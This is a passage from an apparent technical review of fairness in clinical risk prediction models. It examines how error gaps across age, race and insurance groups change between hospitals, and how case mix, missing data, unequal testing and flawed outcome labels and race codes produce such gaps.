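They call a combination of these a compound shift. There is also a condition under which a gap in equalized odds must stay the same. If X stands for the inputs, Y for the outcome and G for the group, the condition is:

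Pr(X | Y, G, old hospital) = Pr(X | Y, G, new hospital)

Suppose patients from the same group with the same outcome have the same distribution of measurements in both hospitals. A fixed model then flags the same share of them in each, so every group's TPR and FPR stay the same.

A change in group sizes alone satisfies this condition. If a model catches 60% of deaths among White patients and 40% among Black patients, the gap is 20 points whether Black patients make up 5% or 50% of the hospital's patients. The overall TPR would fall as their share rose.

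The patients within each group also differ between hospitals. Suppose a model catches 40% of deaths among patients under 70 and 20% among older patients, whatever their insurance. If 80% of the Medicare patients who die are 70 or over, compared with 20% of the privately insured, the model catches 24% of deaths in the Medicare group and 36% in the private group. At a hospital where only half of the Medicare patients who die are 70 or over, it catches 30% of deaths in the Medicare group. If the private group's rate stays at 36%, the insurance gap falls from 12 points to 6, even though the model catches the same share of deaths in each age group as before.

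Schrouff and colleagues found a change of this kind within the Boston hospital. They trained a model on 17,641 MIMIC-III patients from the medical, surgical and trauma ICUs to predict whether a stay would last more than three days, then tested it on 10,442 patients from the two cardiac units. The accuracy gap between women and men grew from 1 percentage point to 2.7 in the cardiac units. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both sets of units, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups with the least accurate predictions in the first set and the most accurate in the cardiac units.

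To find the cause, the team tested each type of variable in turn, after reweighting the patients so that the factors influencing that variable matched across the two settings. Age, sex, other illnesses and treatments all differed. After adjusting for those, the team found no significant difference in laboratory results, vital signs or the outcome. The model's inputs also did not include the reason for admission, which probably explains many of the differences between a cardiac unit and a general one.

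Differences in measurement are harder to separate from differences in patients. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested foundation models, which learn general patterns from millions of unlabeled records before they are adapted to a particular prediction. One model, trained on Stanford's records, did consistently worse at Columbia University's hospital in New York than a model of the same design trained on Columbia's records. It also did worse than simpler models built for each task.

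Columbia patients averaged 118.4 distinct recorded events a year, and Stanford patients averaged 28.6. Some of that difference may reflect how sick the patients were, and some probably reflects what each hospital records. If a model associates sparse records with good health, it will underestimate risk for whichever group has the sparser records at the new hospital. This can create a gap even between groups that are equally sick.

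The same study gives some reason for optimism about models used at the hospital where they were trained. At Columbia and on MIMIC-IV, all six foundation models had smaller average gaps by sex, race and frequency of health care use than the best conventional model. The result for race is less certain because most Columbia patients have no recorded race.

Label shift is easiest to see in outcomes that depend on a hospital's decisions. Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (*Foundation models for electronic health records*, 2025) trained a model on MIMIC-IV and moved it to the University of Chicago's hospital. About 65% of patients in the Chicago test data were Black, compared with 17% in the Boston data.

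| Outcome | AUROC in Boston | AUROC in Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 0.902 | 0.878 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.783 | 0.651 |
| Mechanical ventilation after the first day | 0.853 | 0.610 |
| Admission to intensive care after the first day | 0.795 | 0.529 |

In Chicago, predictions of death remained almost as accurate, while predictions of ICU admission became little better than guessing. Death means the same thing in every hospital, but ICU admission also depends on free beds and local rules, so two patients with identical measurements can have different outcomes in different hospitals. The Chicago records date from March 2020 to March 2022, so the pandemic may account for much of the drop. The AUROC for ICU admission rose to 0.766 after the team adjusted the model for each task using Boston data and then a small sample of Chicago data.

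Burkhart and colleagues did not break these results down by race. A label shift would create a new gap if it affected one group more than others. For example, if the new hospital sent older patients to intensive care less readily than the Boston hospital did, the model would raise more false alarms for older patients there.

### A gap that stayed the same

Some gaps do carry over. *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* (Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues, 2022) applied CHARGE-AF, a published score for the five-year risk of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), to three datasets: Explorys, which pools records from many US health systems (4.75 million people); the Mass General Brigham network in New England (174,644); and UK Biobank, a study of British volunteers (445,329).

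In Explorys, the score's true positive rate at ages 65 to 74 was 31 percentage points lower for women than for men. At ages 75 to 84, it was 17 points lower for Black patients than for White patients. The pattern was similar in the New England network and weaker in UK Biobank. The score also ranked older patients less accurately. In Explorys, the chance that it gave the higher rank to whichever of two patients developed the condition sooner fell from 0.72 at ages 45 to 54 to 0.57 at ages 85 to 90.

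These gaps come largely from the formula. The score adds risk for White patients, so Black patients with otherwise identical measurements fall below the threshold more often. It doesn't use sex, but its use of height and weight probably explains much of the lower risk it assigns to women. The formula is the same at every hospital that uses the score, which would explain why the two US datasets agree. The datasets are also large enough, with hundreds of thousands of people, that chance has little effect on the results.

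### Transfers between ten hospitals

Comparing Boston and Stanford covers only one move between hospitals. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, studied many moves using eICU, a public database of intensive care stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They picked the ten hospitals with the most usable stays, trained a model at each one to predict death in the hospital, and tested it at the others. Each model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a risk. The 14 inputs included age, temperature, urine output and a score of consciousness. Each training and test sample had 1,631 stays, so that sample size could not explain differences between hospitals.

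The team combined Black, Hispanic and Asian patients into a minority group and everyone else into a majority group, and compared the share of deaths that the model missed in each. Across all pairs of hospitals, the median gap was 9.2 percentage points, and the middle half of the results lay between 4.6 and 16.8. The model missed a larger share of deaths in the minority group for some pairs and in the majority group for others.

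The median AUROC was 0.801, and models typically lost only about 0.02 of AUROC when they moved between hospitals. The racial gap did not change most where AUROC or calibration changed most, so a hospital that checks only the overall AUROC of an imported model would learn little about the model's demographic gaps.

When Singh and colleagues pooled hospitals into four US regions and used 5,000 stays from each, the typical loss of AUROC almost disappeared. The median racial gap more than halved, to 4.0 points, but they correctly conclude that pooling does not remove the disparity.

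Chance could account for much of both figures. In a test sample of 1,631 stays with a 7% death rate, where one patient in five belongs to the minority group, about 23 minority patients would die. If the model truly missed 30% of deaths in both groups, random variation would still produce a median gap of about 7 points. With 5,000 stays, the same calculation gives about 4 points. The assumptions are rough, but these results are close to the observed 9.2 and 4.0. One of the ten hospitals had only 74 minority patients, and its gaps were far from those at the other nine.

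The study also looked for reasons the hospitals differed, using a causal discovery algorithm, which infers from statistical patterns which variables may directly influence others. The algorithm linked the hospital directly to patients' age and race, three of six vital signs and three of six laboratory measurements. It linked race directly to nine of the inputs, including systolic blood pressure and whether the admission was for planned surgery. Four of those nine were also directly linked to the hospital.

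The last finding is the most relevant to the gaps. If race is associated with different measurements at different hospitals, a model that learned the relationship between measurements and death at one hospital may work well for a racial group there but not elsewhere. Singh and colleagues caution that their graph summarizes patterns in the data and doesn't prove cause and effect. Race may also stand in for things the database doesn't record, such as differences in care. The overall difference between two hospitals' data was only weakly correlated with the loss of performance, so a large difference doesn't reliably predict a large loss.

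### Adding another hospital's records

A hospital with too few patients can also train on records from elsewhere. Two studies of 12 eICU hospitals found that the results are hard to predict, although the extra records should help small demographic groups in particular.

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, found that differences in racial mix between hospitals did not significantly predict how much AUROC a model lost when it moved, even though the share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53% across the 12 hospitals. A better predictor was how easily a classifier could tell two hospitals' patients apart using all their data, although its correlation with the loss was only 0.30.

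The team then added records from the three most similar hospitals to a hospital's own training data. At one hospital, the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 33 percentage points to 5. At another, it rose from 20 to 45, which Shen and colleagues suspect was due to small samples. Accuracy for the worst-served group there dropped from 75% to 50%, the change one patient would make in a group of four.

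Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 stays from one hospital, then added 1,000 more from the same hospital or another. At one hospital, adding records from any other source raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost always lowered it for patients in the "Other" category. At a second hospital, accuracy for Black patients sometimes fell significantly while overall accuracy rose, even when the added records came from the same hospital. Neither the number nor the share of added patients from a group reliably predicted whether that group would benefit.

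The mismatch between the share of a group's patients whom the model flagged and the share who died was a better guide. When the added data reduced that mismatch, accuracy for the group tended to rise. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that flags 5% of a group in which 15% die must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. The Boston model had a large mismatch at Stanford, where it flagged about 3% of patients and 10% died.

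Tan and colleagues found similar inconsistency on MIMIC-IV, where they treated emergency, urgent and elective admissions as separate sources. Adding emergency records to a model for urgent admissions raised accuracy by 1.6 points for White patients and lowered it by 4.2 points for Black patients. But the urgent admissions included only 17 Black patients, so one changed prediction would move accuracy for that group by about six points.

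## Outcome frequency, age and severity of illness

Some error gaps would remain even if a model estimated every patient's risk correctly. In the Boston intensive care cohort of Röösli and colleagues, stays by patients aged 90 and over ended in death almost four times as often as stays by patients under 30. When groups differ this much in how ill they are, a model's error rates at the alarm threshold usually differ between them, and so does how well it ranks patients. This is the most likely reason that age gaps are large when a model predicts death in the hospital, but it explains much less of the gaps between racial groups.

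### Correct risks and unequal errors

Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 30% or 70%, and both figures are correct. Staff respond to any risk above 50%. In group A, 20% of patients have the higher risk, and in group B, 50% do. For 1,000 patients in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 70% risk, all flagged | 200 | 500 |
| Patients at 30% risk, none flagged | 800 | 500 |
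| Patients who have the event | 380 | 500 |
| Events among flagged patients | 140 | 350 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 37% | 70% |
| False alarms | 60 | 150 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 10% | 30% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 70% | 70% |

Patients with the same risk get the same result in either group, and an alarm is equally reliable in both. Yet the model misses 63% of the events in group A and 30% in group B. The resulting equalized odds gap (EO) is 27 points. Most events in group A happen to patients at 30% risk, because group A has so many of these patients.

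To close the TPR gap by catching 70% of the events in group A, the hospital would have to flag just over half of group A's 30%-risk patients at random. This would raise group A's FPR from 10% to 57%, and staff would respond to some patients in group A while ignoring patients in group B with the same risk.

Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. Whether a threshold is fair depends on the people close to it, but the TPR and FPR average over everyone, including people far from it. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the same problem in lending and policing in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016). If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than White borrowers, the bank may be holding minority borrowers to a stricter standard, or the two groups may just have different distributions of risk. They analyzed 4.5 million police stops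 in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can produce misleading results in practice. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) concludes that differences in error rates reflect each group's distribution of risk more than the quality of the decisions.

A difference in outcome frequency does not always create such a gap. Pfohl and colleagues describe two kinds of difference between patient groups, rather than between hospitals. In covariate shift, the same measurements carry the same risk in every group, but a larger share of one group has high-risk measurements. The best possible model is calibrated in both groups but has unequal error rates, as in the example. In label shift, patients who die have the same distribution of measurements in both groups, and so do survivors, but a larger share of one group dies. A model that does not use group membership has the same TPR and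 FPR in both groups, but its predicted risks are wrong for at least one of them. Differences in severity are closer to covariate shift.

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) evaluates four models that predict whether patients will stay in medication treatment for opioid use disorder. AUROC was broadly similar across race, ethnicity and age, but true and false positive rates differed between groups at the chosen threshold.

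In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in chest X-rays from the Boston and Stanford hospitals. They tested 117 models at each hospital, and none had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups. The false positive rate differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median gaps of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. These results don't prove that outcome frequency is the cause, because anything that raises one group's scores overall would have the same effect.

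### Why some groups are harder to rank

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it needs a separate explanation. In the example it is 0.64 in group A and 0.70 in group B, so the group with more events is the easier one to rank. What matters is how widely the risks vary within a group. If s₁ and s₀ are again a calibrated model's average predicted risks for patients with and without the event, and p is the outcome frequency, then:

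s₁ − s₀ = Var(R) / (p × (1 − p))

Var(R) is the variance of the predicted risks. If everyone in a group has a similar predicted risk, the variance is small, and the patients who die have predicted risks close to those of the patients who survive.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be in the earlier comparison of young and old ICU patients. Among 1,000 young patients, 900 have a 1% risk of death and 100 have a 50% risk. About 6% die, and a perfect estimate of risk has an AUROC of 0.90. Among 1,000 very old patients, half have a 10% risk and half have a 30% risk. Of these, 20% die, and a perfect estimate has an AUROC of only 0.66. The difference between s₁ and s₀ is 0.39 among the young and 0.06 among the old. The death rates in this example are close to those of the youngest and oldest patients in the Boston cohort.

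The relationship can reverse outside intensive care. In the Scottish audit by Thoma and colleagues, AUROC was generally higher for people over 65 than for people under 25, although older people had more emergency admissions. In a whole population, older people range from healthy to very ill, while most young people have a similarly low risk. ICU patients are already seriously ill, and few of the oldest have a risk near zero.

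Part of an age gap in AUROC can also come from how researchers divide patients into age bands. Age helps a model rank patients, but it helps less within a narrow band. A band of everyone under 55 retains much more of this information than a band from 67 to 78.

Outcome frequency can also affect which model a team selects. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* tests its proof about AUPRC on four datasets common in fairness research. Results were mixed where groups had similar outcome frequencies, but the more the frequencies differed, the more AUPRC favored the group where the outcome was more common. For hospital deaths, that group would usually be older patients.

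### Evidence from MIMIC-IV

Meng and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 43,005 ICU stays. They trained five neural networks to predict death in the hospital and compared AUROC across 16 groups defined by five attributes. Their published counts give these death rates:

| Attribute | Death rate by group |
|---|---|
| Age | Roughly 3–4% under 55 and 12% at 78 and over (estimated from the age quartiles) |
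| Ethnicity | Hispanic 5.3%, Black 5.9%, Other 6.5%, White 6.6%, Asian 8.3% |
| Marital status | Single 5.5%, married 6.4%, divorced or widowed 8.5% |
| Insurance | Private or other 5.9%, Medicare or Medicaid 8.9% |
| Gender | Men 7.0%, women 7.9% |

Groups with higher death rates had lower AUROC, with a correlation of −0.92. The largest AUROC gap was 0.08. The paper plots each group's AUROC without giving the values, but describes the gap between young and old patients as the clearest, with better predictions for those under 55. Gaps by ethnicity, gender and insurance were small. Group size made little difference.

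The p-value (below 0.00001) makes the correlation look more certain than it is, because the 16 groups overlap. Each patient with complete data counts once for each attribute, so such a patient's death affects the results for age, gender, marital status, insurance and ethnicity.

Results for cancer patients support the severity explanation without relying on age. About 16% of patients with blood cancers or metastatic cancer died, more than twice the overall rate of 7.4%. All five models ranked their risk less accurately, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.88 compared with 0.90 to 0.96 for all patients. The largest gap between groups was also wider among these patients, at 0.11.

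Shafiq, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis*, studied a broader set of patients from the same hospital. Their data cover 129,095 emergency department visits in MIMIC-IV with a recorded electrocardiogram. Their model, PRISM, answers 1,443 yes-or-no questions about each visit, mostly about diagnoses, but also about deterioration, ICU admission and death. The age comparison uses 6,356 test patients:

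| Age | Share of test records with the event | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 27% | 0.928 | 0.096 |
| 40–54 | 42% | 0.924 | 0.115 |
| 55–69 | 52% | 0.897 | 0.138 |
| 70–84 | 57% | 0.887 | 0.136 |
| 85 and over | 60% | 0.868 | 0.173 |

Across 11 groups defined by sex, age and ethnicity, the correlation between event rate and AUROC was −0.78. This excludes Hispanic patients, who had the lowest AUROC (0.822) despite a fairly low event rate. Including them, using the published figures, weakens the correlation to about −0.32. Their AUROC is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 0.92, so they may not be a real exception.

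The event rates are also partly artificial because the team sampled equal numbers of records with and without the event for each question. The 60% rate for people over 85 is therefore not how often these events happen to them, but the rates still show which groups have relatively more events.

PRISM's calibration error rose from 0.096 in the youngest patients to 0.173 in the oldest. More severe illness alone would not make a perfect model less well calibrated. The artificial sampling distorts calibration, but the increase suggests that PRISM's risk estimates may also have been worse for older patients. Shafiq and colleagues conclude that the pattern fits a difference in case mix (the mix of patients and illnesses in each group) but does not establish it as the cause. Neither they nor Meng and colleagues compared young and old patients who were equally ill.

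Age gaps were small in *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, which predicted readmission. AUROC differed by only 0.012 between five age bands and was highest for the oldest patients (0.697). The share of readmissions missed differed by 1.6 percentage points. The model separated patients weakly at every age, with an overall AUROC of only about 0.69. The large age gaps in studies of death may therefore not apply to other outcomes.

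### What this explains about STARR, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV

The surgical cohorts in the FairEHR-CLP comparison had very different outcome frequencies, with delirium in 6% of cases on MIMIC-III and 50% on MIMIC-IV. The effect of this difference on EO can be estimated. Suppose a calibrated model has an AUROC of 0.80 in each of two groups, and the odds of the event are about 1.6 times as high in one group as in the other. The alarm threshold is 50%. If the log-odds of the predicted risks follow bell curves of equal width for patients with and without the event, the results are:

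| Outcome frequency in the two groups | TPR | FPR | EO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 8% | 3% and 7% | 0.1% and 0.4% | 2.3 |
| 44% and 56% | 65% and 79% | 21% and 35% | 13.5 |

The same relative difference between groups produces an EO about six times as large when the event is common as when it is rare. For a rare event, almost no patients reach a predicted risk of 50%, so the model misses nearly every event in both groups and the gap looks small.

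The delirium EO gaps barely differed between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, and MIMIC-III had the largest average EO, though by this reasoning its gaps should have been much smaller than MIMIC-IV's. Outcome frequency therefore can't be the main reason the datasets rank as they do by EO. Chance is a strong candidate for what widened the gaps on MIMIC-III or narrowed them on MIMIC-IV, since so few MIMIC-III test patients had delirium. The fairness training may also have worked better on the larger dataset.

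Age overtook race on MIMIC-IV, a small change in order that may be due to chance. If it isn't, outcome frequency might explain it, because delirium and readmission may have varied more with age there than with race. Outside readers can't check this without outcome rates for each subgroup.

Severity does not explain the racial gap that Röösli and colleagues found in Boston. Black patients there died less often than White patients, so based on the pattern in MIMIC-IV, their AUROC should have been higher, but it was lower. Severity also does not explain the Boston model's worse predictions for Medicaid patients, who died about as often as privately insured patients. It is more relevant to Medicare patients, most of whom are older.

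### A gap with an explanation can still harm patients

In group A of the example, 240 of the 380 patients who have the event get no alarm. If an alarm leads to a home visit or closer monitoring, those 240 miss that help even though the model's risk estimates were correct.

The best possible model is also only the best for the data it receives. Better data or a better method can reduce errors in the groups that are hardest to predict, as the five models in the study by Meng and colleagues show. They used the same patients, so case mix can't explain the differences between them:

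| Model | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, lowest group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInt | 0.900 | 0.832 | 0.068 |
| TCN | 0.937 | 0.883 | 0.054 |
| LSTM | 0.941 | 0.896 | 0.045 |
| Transformer | 0.941 | 0.898 | 0.043 |
| IMV-LSTM | 0.955 | 0.918 | 0.037 |

In the lowest group, AutoInt gave a survivor a higher risk than a patient who died in about 17% of pairs, compared with about 8% for IMV-LSTM. In every model, the lowest group's share of wrongly ranked pairs was 1.7 to 1.9 times the overall share. This steady ratio suggests that some patients are harder to rank, but using IMV-LSTM instead of AutoInt still roughly halved the errors in the lowest group.

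Severity can result from unequal treatment. Pfohl and colleagues note that social conditions contribute to differences in health between racial and ethnic groups. If one group arrives at the hospital sicker because it had worse access to care, adjusting for severity takes that disadvantage as given. Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) report in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, the journal version of the same study, that Black patients received mechanical ventilation less often and for shorter periods on average. They caution that unmeasured differences between patients could explain this.

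The abstract of the study's 2021 preprint calls the models "generally fair", but the 2022 abstract reports unfairness, citing the differences in ventilation and the models' unequal reliance on race across groups. The AUROC results are the same in both versions, and the 2022 results section still calls the models "in general fair". The judgment depends on whether fairness means similar AUROC or something broader.

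Even accurate predictions can cause harm through the decisions they lead to. If doctors limit treatment for an 85-year-old because a model predicts death, the patient becomes more likely to die, and if they do, the prediction counts as correct. If this happened often, the model's AUROC for older patients could rise while their care got worse.

### Adjusting for case mix

The reweighting check that Pfohl and colleagues propose can test whether case mix accounts for a gap. Researchers choose a variable V to hold constant and give each patient in the whole population a weight proportional to Pr(G = a | V), the chance that someone with that value of V belongs to group a. They then calculate:

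Tₐ = performance in group a − performance in the reweighted population

In the example, V could be the predicted risk. Reweighting all 2,000 patients so that 20% have a 70% risk gives a TPR of 37%, the same as in group A. Tₐ is therefore zero, and differences in risk account for the gap.

The right variable to hold constant, V, depends on why the groups differ. If the model does not use group membership, holding the inputs constant works under covariate shift, and holding the outcome constant works under label shift. Holding the predicted risk constant tests whether the same score corresponds to the same actual risk in every group.

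A poor model can also pass that last test. A model that gave everyone in group A the group's average risk of 38% would be calibrated for the group, but it would flag nobody and miss all 380 events.

The check on inputs does not work for age bands if age is one of the inputs. Age determines a patient's band, so patients outside the band get a weight of zero, the reweighted population is the band itself, and Tₐ is zero for any model. Researchers would therefore have to hold measures of illness constant but leave age out.

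Another method is to resample the test patients so that groups have a similar case mix. Lotfinia and colleagues cite an earlier chest X-ray study in which Glocker and colleagues adjusted the test sets for racial imbalance, age and disease prevalence. This reduced some of the differences in error rates between racial groups.

Researchers could use a similar comparison to test whether severity explains age gaps in intensive care. They could match young and old patients on SOFA, an organ failure score that does not include age and that public code for MIMIC-IV already calculates. If the AUROC gap mostly disappeared among patients with similar scores, severity would be the likely cause. If it remained, the next step would be to examine the model or its data.

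## Missing measurements, outcome labels and demographic codes

Case mix doesn't explain why the Boston death model worked less well for Black and Medicaid patients, so the hospital record itself is another possible source of gaps. Staff may measure some patients less often than others, or fail to record an outcome that happened. Race and insurance codes may also put patients in groups that don't fit them well. There is good evidence that all of this happens and differs between hospitals. It is much harder to say how much of any particular gap these problems cause, because researchers rarely have a correct record to compare with.

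### Missing measurements

Röösli and colleagues counted the ICU stays that had no value at all for each model input in the first 48 hours. These are some of the inputs:

| Input | Boston: stays with no value | Stanford: stays with no value |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 81.0% | 9.7% |
| Inspired oxygen | 70.5% | 43.5% |
| Weight | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Blood acidity (pH) | 17.3% | 22.2% |
| Coma score, verbal part | 1.0% | 14.7% |
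| Respiratory rate | 1.3% | 13.7% |
| Blood glucose | 0.1% | 9.8% |
| Heart rate | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The model fills gaps with normal values, so a Stanford patient with no verbal score was entered as fully alert. The benchmark also flags which values were filled in, but almost every Boston patient had a verbal score, so the model had few examples to learn what a missing score means. Staff can't test the speech of a patient on a ventilator, so some of the Stanford patients with no score may have been among the sickest.

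This may be one reason the Boston model predicted too little risk at Stanford. Inspired oxygen could have had the opposite effect, because Stanford staff recorded it more often, so fewer patients were assigned the default value for room air.

Missing values can create a gap between groups only if they are more common in one group than in another. Suppose half of the deaths in every group follow a low coma score, and a model catches exactly those deaths when the score is recorded. If 1% of the scores are missing in one group and 15% in another, the true positive rate (TPR) is 49.5% in the first and 42.5% in the second, although the patients are equally sick. Röösli and colleagues report missing values only for each whole cohort, so it is unknown whether Black or Medicaid patients had sparser records at either hospital.

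Other studies suggest that poorer patients do have sparser records. Razzano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, reviewed 17 studies of low-income patients in US health systems, including one of children with asthma at a Mayo Clinic practice in Minnesota. That study ranked families by the value and size of their homes and compared the poorest quarter with the rest. Asthma severity was missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others. The balanced error rate, which is the average of the false positive rate (FPR) and the share of events missed, was 1.35 times as high for the poorer children.

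The study is weak evidence that the missing data caused the errors. Only 15 of the 113 children in the test data came from the poorest quarter, and eight of those 15 had an asthma attack in the following year, so one more missed attack would have raised the group's balanced error rate by about six percentage points. The simpler of the study's two models didn't use asthma severity as an input, so a missing severity entry could not have caused its errors directly. The missing entry may instead be a sign that the whole record contained little information.

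Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, found a smaller difference in a much larger group. They predicted dementia for 19,572 people in Minnesota from five years of diagnoses. People in the most deprived areas had no recorded visit in 0.71 of the five years on average, compared with 0.54 for everyone else. Their random forest had a balanced error rate of 27.7% for people in the most deprived areas and 25.8% for everyone else.

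### Unequal laboratory testing

A laboratory result exists only if a doctor ordered the test, so differences in ordering can become differences in the data. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, studied emergency department visits by Black and White patients, with 336,824 visits from the Boston hospital in MIMIC-IV and 541,310 from the University of Michigan.

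In Boston, doctors ordered a complete blood count in 69.6% of visits by White patients and 60.5% of visits by Black patients. But the White patients were nine years older on average, and triage nurses had rated their cases as more urgent. The team therefore paired visits by Black and White patients of the same age and sex with the same complaint and triage score. Most of the difference disappeared:

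| Test | White patients, Boston | Black patients, Boston | Difference in Boston (points) | Difference in Michigan (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Troponin (a marker of heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 | −2.2 |

The remaining differences are small but nearly identical at the two hospitals, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Nurses may judge the urgency of Black and White patients differently, so the team repeated the comparison without the triage score and got similar results. Only about half of the Black patients' visits in Boston had a match, so the results may not apply to patients with unusual complaints.

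Many models of sepsis and other infections count untested patients as not having the disease. If blood cultures were equally likely to find an infection in both groups, Black patients would have about 8% fewer recorded infections than similar White patients. A model trained on those records would slightly underestimate Black patients' risk. This effect is too small to explain the largest racial gaps in other studies.

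Testing also varies by ward and by test. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) examined tests for blood lactate, which doctors use to diagnose septic shock, among ICU patients with sepsis in MIMIC-IV. After adjusting for illness and other factors, the odds of a lactate test on the first day were 1.19 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. Women had about 6% fewer tests than men over the whole stay. The number of patients covered by the first-day result is unclear, because the published table of 15,601 patients lists nobody without a first-day lactate value.

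Admission decisions also affect the training data. In the matched Boston visits, doctors admitted 37.7% of White patients and 35.0% of Black patients. The training data for a model built on inpatients already reflect this difference because they exclude the people whom doctors sent home.

### When the outcome label is wrong

A flawed outcome label can be more damaging than a missing input because researchers use the label both to train the model and to judge it. The best-known example, which *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* summarizes, is a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with chronic illness. The algorithm predicted future health care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

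The US health care system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients are less likely to seek and receive care. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients for whom the algorithm predicted the same cost. Correcting for this would have raised the Black share of the patients it selected automatically from 18% to 47%. The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups, so an audit comparing predicted with actual costs would have found no problem.

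Diagnoses can cause similar errors in a model. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients in each of two groups develop delirium, and staff record 80 of the cases in group A and 50 in group B. In each group, a model flags 60 of the true cases and 90 other patients. Within each group, staff are equally likely to record a case whether or not the model flags it.

| | True value, both groups | Measured, group A | Measured, group B |
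|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with delirium | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Patients flagged who have delirium | 60 | 48 | 30 |
| TPR | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| FPR | 10% | 11.1% | 12.6% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 40% | 32% | 20% |

The model treats the two groups identically, but its alarms would appear much less reliable in group B in an audit. A new model trained on these records would learn that the average risk is 8% in group A and 5% in group B, and so would raise too few alarms in group B. It would nevertheless appear well calibrated in an audit based on the same records.

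The TPR is unaffected in this example only because staff miss cases at random. In practice, they probably miss mild cases more often than severe ones, and severe cases are also easier for a model to predict. If staff recorded only the most obvious cases in group B, the model would seem to catch a larger share of cases there, and it could appear to work best for the group that staff diagnose least accurately.

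Two of the three outcomes in Wang and colleagues' FairEHR-CLP study are open to this problem. Delirium often makes patients quiet and withdrawn, so busy staff can easily overlook it. A diagnosis of opioid use disorder depends on a doctor asking about drug use and the patient answering honestly. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether staff missed these diagnoses more often in some groups. Researchers could partly check this for delirium by comparing recorded cases with the bedside screening results that nurses enter in MIMIC-IV, although some groups may also have been screened less.

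There is some evidence from other diseases. Among the Minnesota children who met standard criteria for asthma, 12% of the poorer ones had no diagnosis, compared with 9.8% of the others. Diagnosis codes can also miss most cases in every group. The same researchers had earlier found that codes identified 31% of children who met the criteria, while software that read the clinical notes identified 81%.

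The most reliable solution is to examine everyone in the same way, whatever their own doctors noticed. Liu and colleagues had labels of this kind for a second group of 3,041 people, who took regular cognitive tests in a research study where a committee decided who had dementia. The balanced error rate was still higher for poorer participants in all four models, by each of three measures of poverty. Dementia diagnoses missing from the labels therefore can't be the only cause of the gap by income, but missed diagnoses could still affect the inputs, which were diagnosis codes from ordinary care.

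All three datasets record readmissions only to the same hospital or hospital system. Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups are readmitted somewhere within 30 days, but 10% of the readmissions in one group and 30% in the other are to hospitals the dataset doesn't cover. The recorded rates would be 18% and 14%, and a model trained on them would learn a difference in risk that doesn't exist.

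Which groups this affects probably depends on where patients live and which hospitals their insurance covers, so the effect could differ between Boston and Stanford. Researchers could estimate its size in the Maryland and Florida databases, which track patients between hospitals, by comparing the gaps for same-hospital readmissions with the gaps for all readmissions.

### What the race codes contain

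The FairEHR-CLP study reports separate error gaps for race and ethnicity on all three datasets, but MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV each have a single field for both. Chang and colleagues, who used MIMIC-IV version 2.0, found that some labels in this field include a nationality and that "Hispanic/Latino" is one of the races. They therefore couldn't identify Black Hispanic or White Hispanic patients in the Boston data, although the Michigan records don't have this limitation.

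The race and ethnicity gaps on the MIMIC datasets must therefore come from the same column. A Hispanic patient there either counts as a separate racial group or has no recorded race, while a patient in STARR can have both a race and Hispanic ethnicity recorded. This could explain part of any difference between the race gaps on STARR and MIMIC, but the published averages don't show how the team classified Hispanic patients.

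Staff can also leave a patient's race unknown. According to Abu Hussein and colleagues, patients or their relatives usually report race in MIMIC-IV, and staff fill it in when neither can. In both cohorts studied by Röösli and colleagues, the "Other" category had the highest death rate of any racial or ethnic group. If it includes patients whose race nobody recorded, a likely reason is that some arrived too ill to answer questions and died before anyone asked.

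The missing information could change the results for other groups. If Black patients accounted for a tenth of the "Other" stays in Boston and died at that category's rate of 18.7%, the true death rate for Black patients would be about 10.4% rather than 9.2%. An audit would also leave out the deaths that happened fastest, so it could misjudge how well the model works for Black patients.

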